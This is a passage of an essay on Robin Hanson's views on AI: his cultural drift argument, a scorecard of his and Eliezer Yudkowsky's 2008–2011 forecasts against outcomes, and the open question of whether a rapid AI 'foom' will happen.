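This partly answers Yudkowsky's 2008 question about which changes Hanson would refuse to accept. It also brings Hanson a little closer to Alexander, because Hanson now wants particular things to survive whether or not his successors would miss them. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* asks from whose point of view drift is a problem, since healthy evolution also replaces some cultures with others. Hanson answers that the evolutionary process itself is the main source of humanity's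 success. That explains why he wants selection to continue, but not why he wants to save anything that selection would discard.

He has not become less tolerant of AIs in general. In September 2026 Hanson published another post on the subject, titled *Don't Other AIs*.

### Who has forecast AI better

Hanson and Yudkowsky made several predictions in their debates between 2008 and 2011 that people can now check.

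| Question | Hanson | Yudkowsky | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would ems or other AI come first? | Ems, by a small margin | Other AI | Other AI |
| Was Cyc, a huge database of facts entered by hand, a promising route to AI? | Yes | No | Leading AIs learned from data without it |
| Would improvements spread between AI projects? | Yes, as designs became more alike | Mostly not | They spread widely, and most leading language models use similar designs |
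| How much would computing power matter? | A great deal | Much less than better algorithms | Progress has used enormous amounts of it |

Yudkowsky was right about the route to AI, and Hanson was mostly right about how the industry would develop. Neither was very confident about whether ems would come first, so the outcome of that question should count for less than the others.

Hanson was not entirely right about sharing. Researchers can easily copy a new design or training method, but it is harder to transfer what one model has learned into another, separately trained model. Yudkowsky was also less clearly wrong about computing power than he seems. He thought a mind of roughly human ability could run on a desktop computer from 2008. Nobody has built one, but that doesn't prove it's impossible.

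They also disagreed about how much AI would need the knowledge people had built up over centuries. In 2017 DeepMind produced AlphaGo Zero, which learned to play Go better than any human without studying human games. Yudkowsky took this as strong support for his view. Hanson thought it was weak evidence, because he had always expected narrow tools to make quick progress. Language models can do a far wider range of tasks, and they learn from vast amounts of human writing, which fits Hanson's view better.

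Hanson has done much worse on timing. In 2014 he thought human-level AI was several centuries away unless ems came first. In 2023 he wrote in Quillette that AIs were at least decades from being able to replace humans in most job tasks. Three years later, even that looks far too long. Yudkowsky mostly refused to name a decade, which was wiser but earns him little credit.

The main prediction remains untested. As Hanson would expect, several companies now have AIs of similar ability, and none has left the rest of the world behind. But a foom could still happen once an AI becomes good enough at improving AI. If progress stays spread across many companies, Hanson will have been right to doubt a foom, and his critics will have to decide what they think of a world more like the one in his book.
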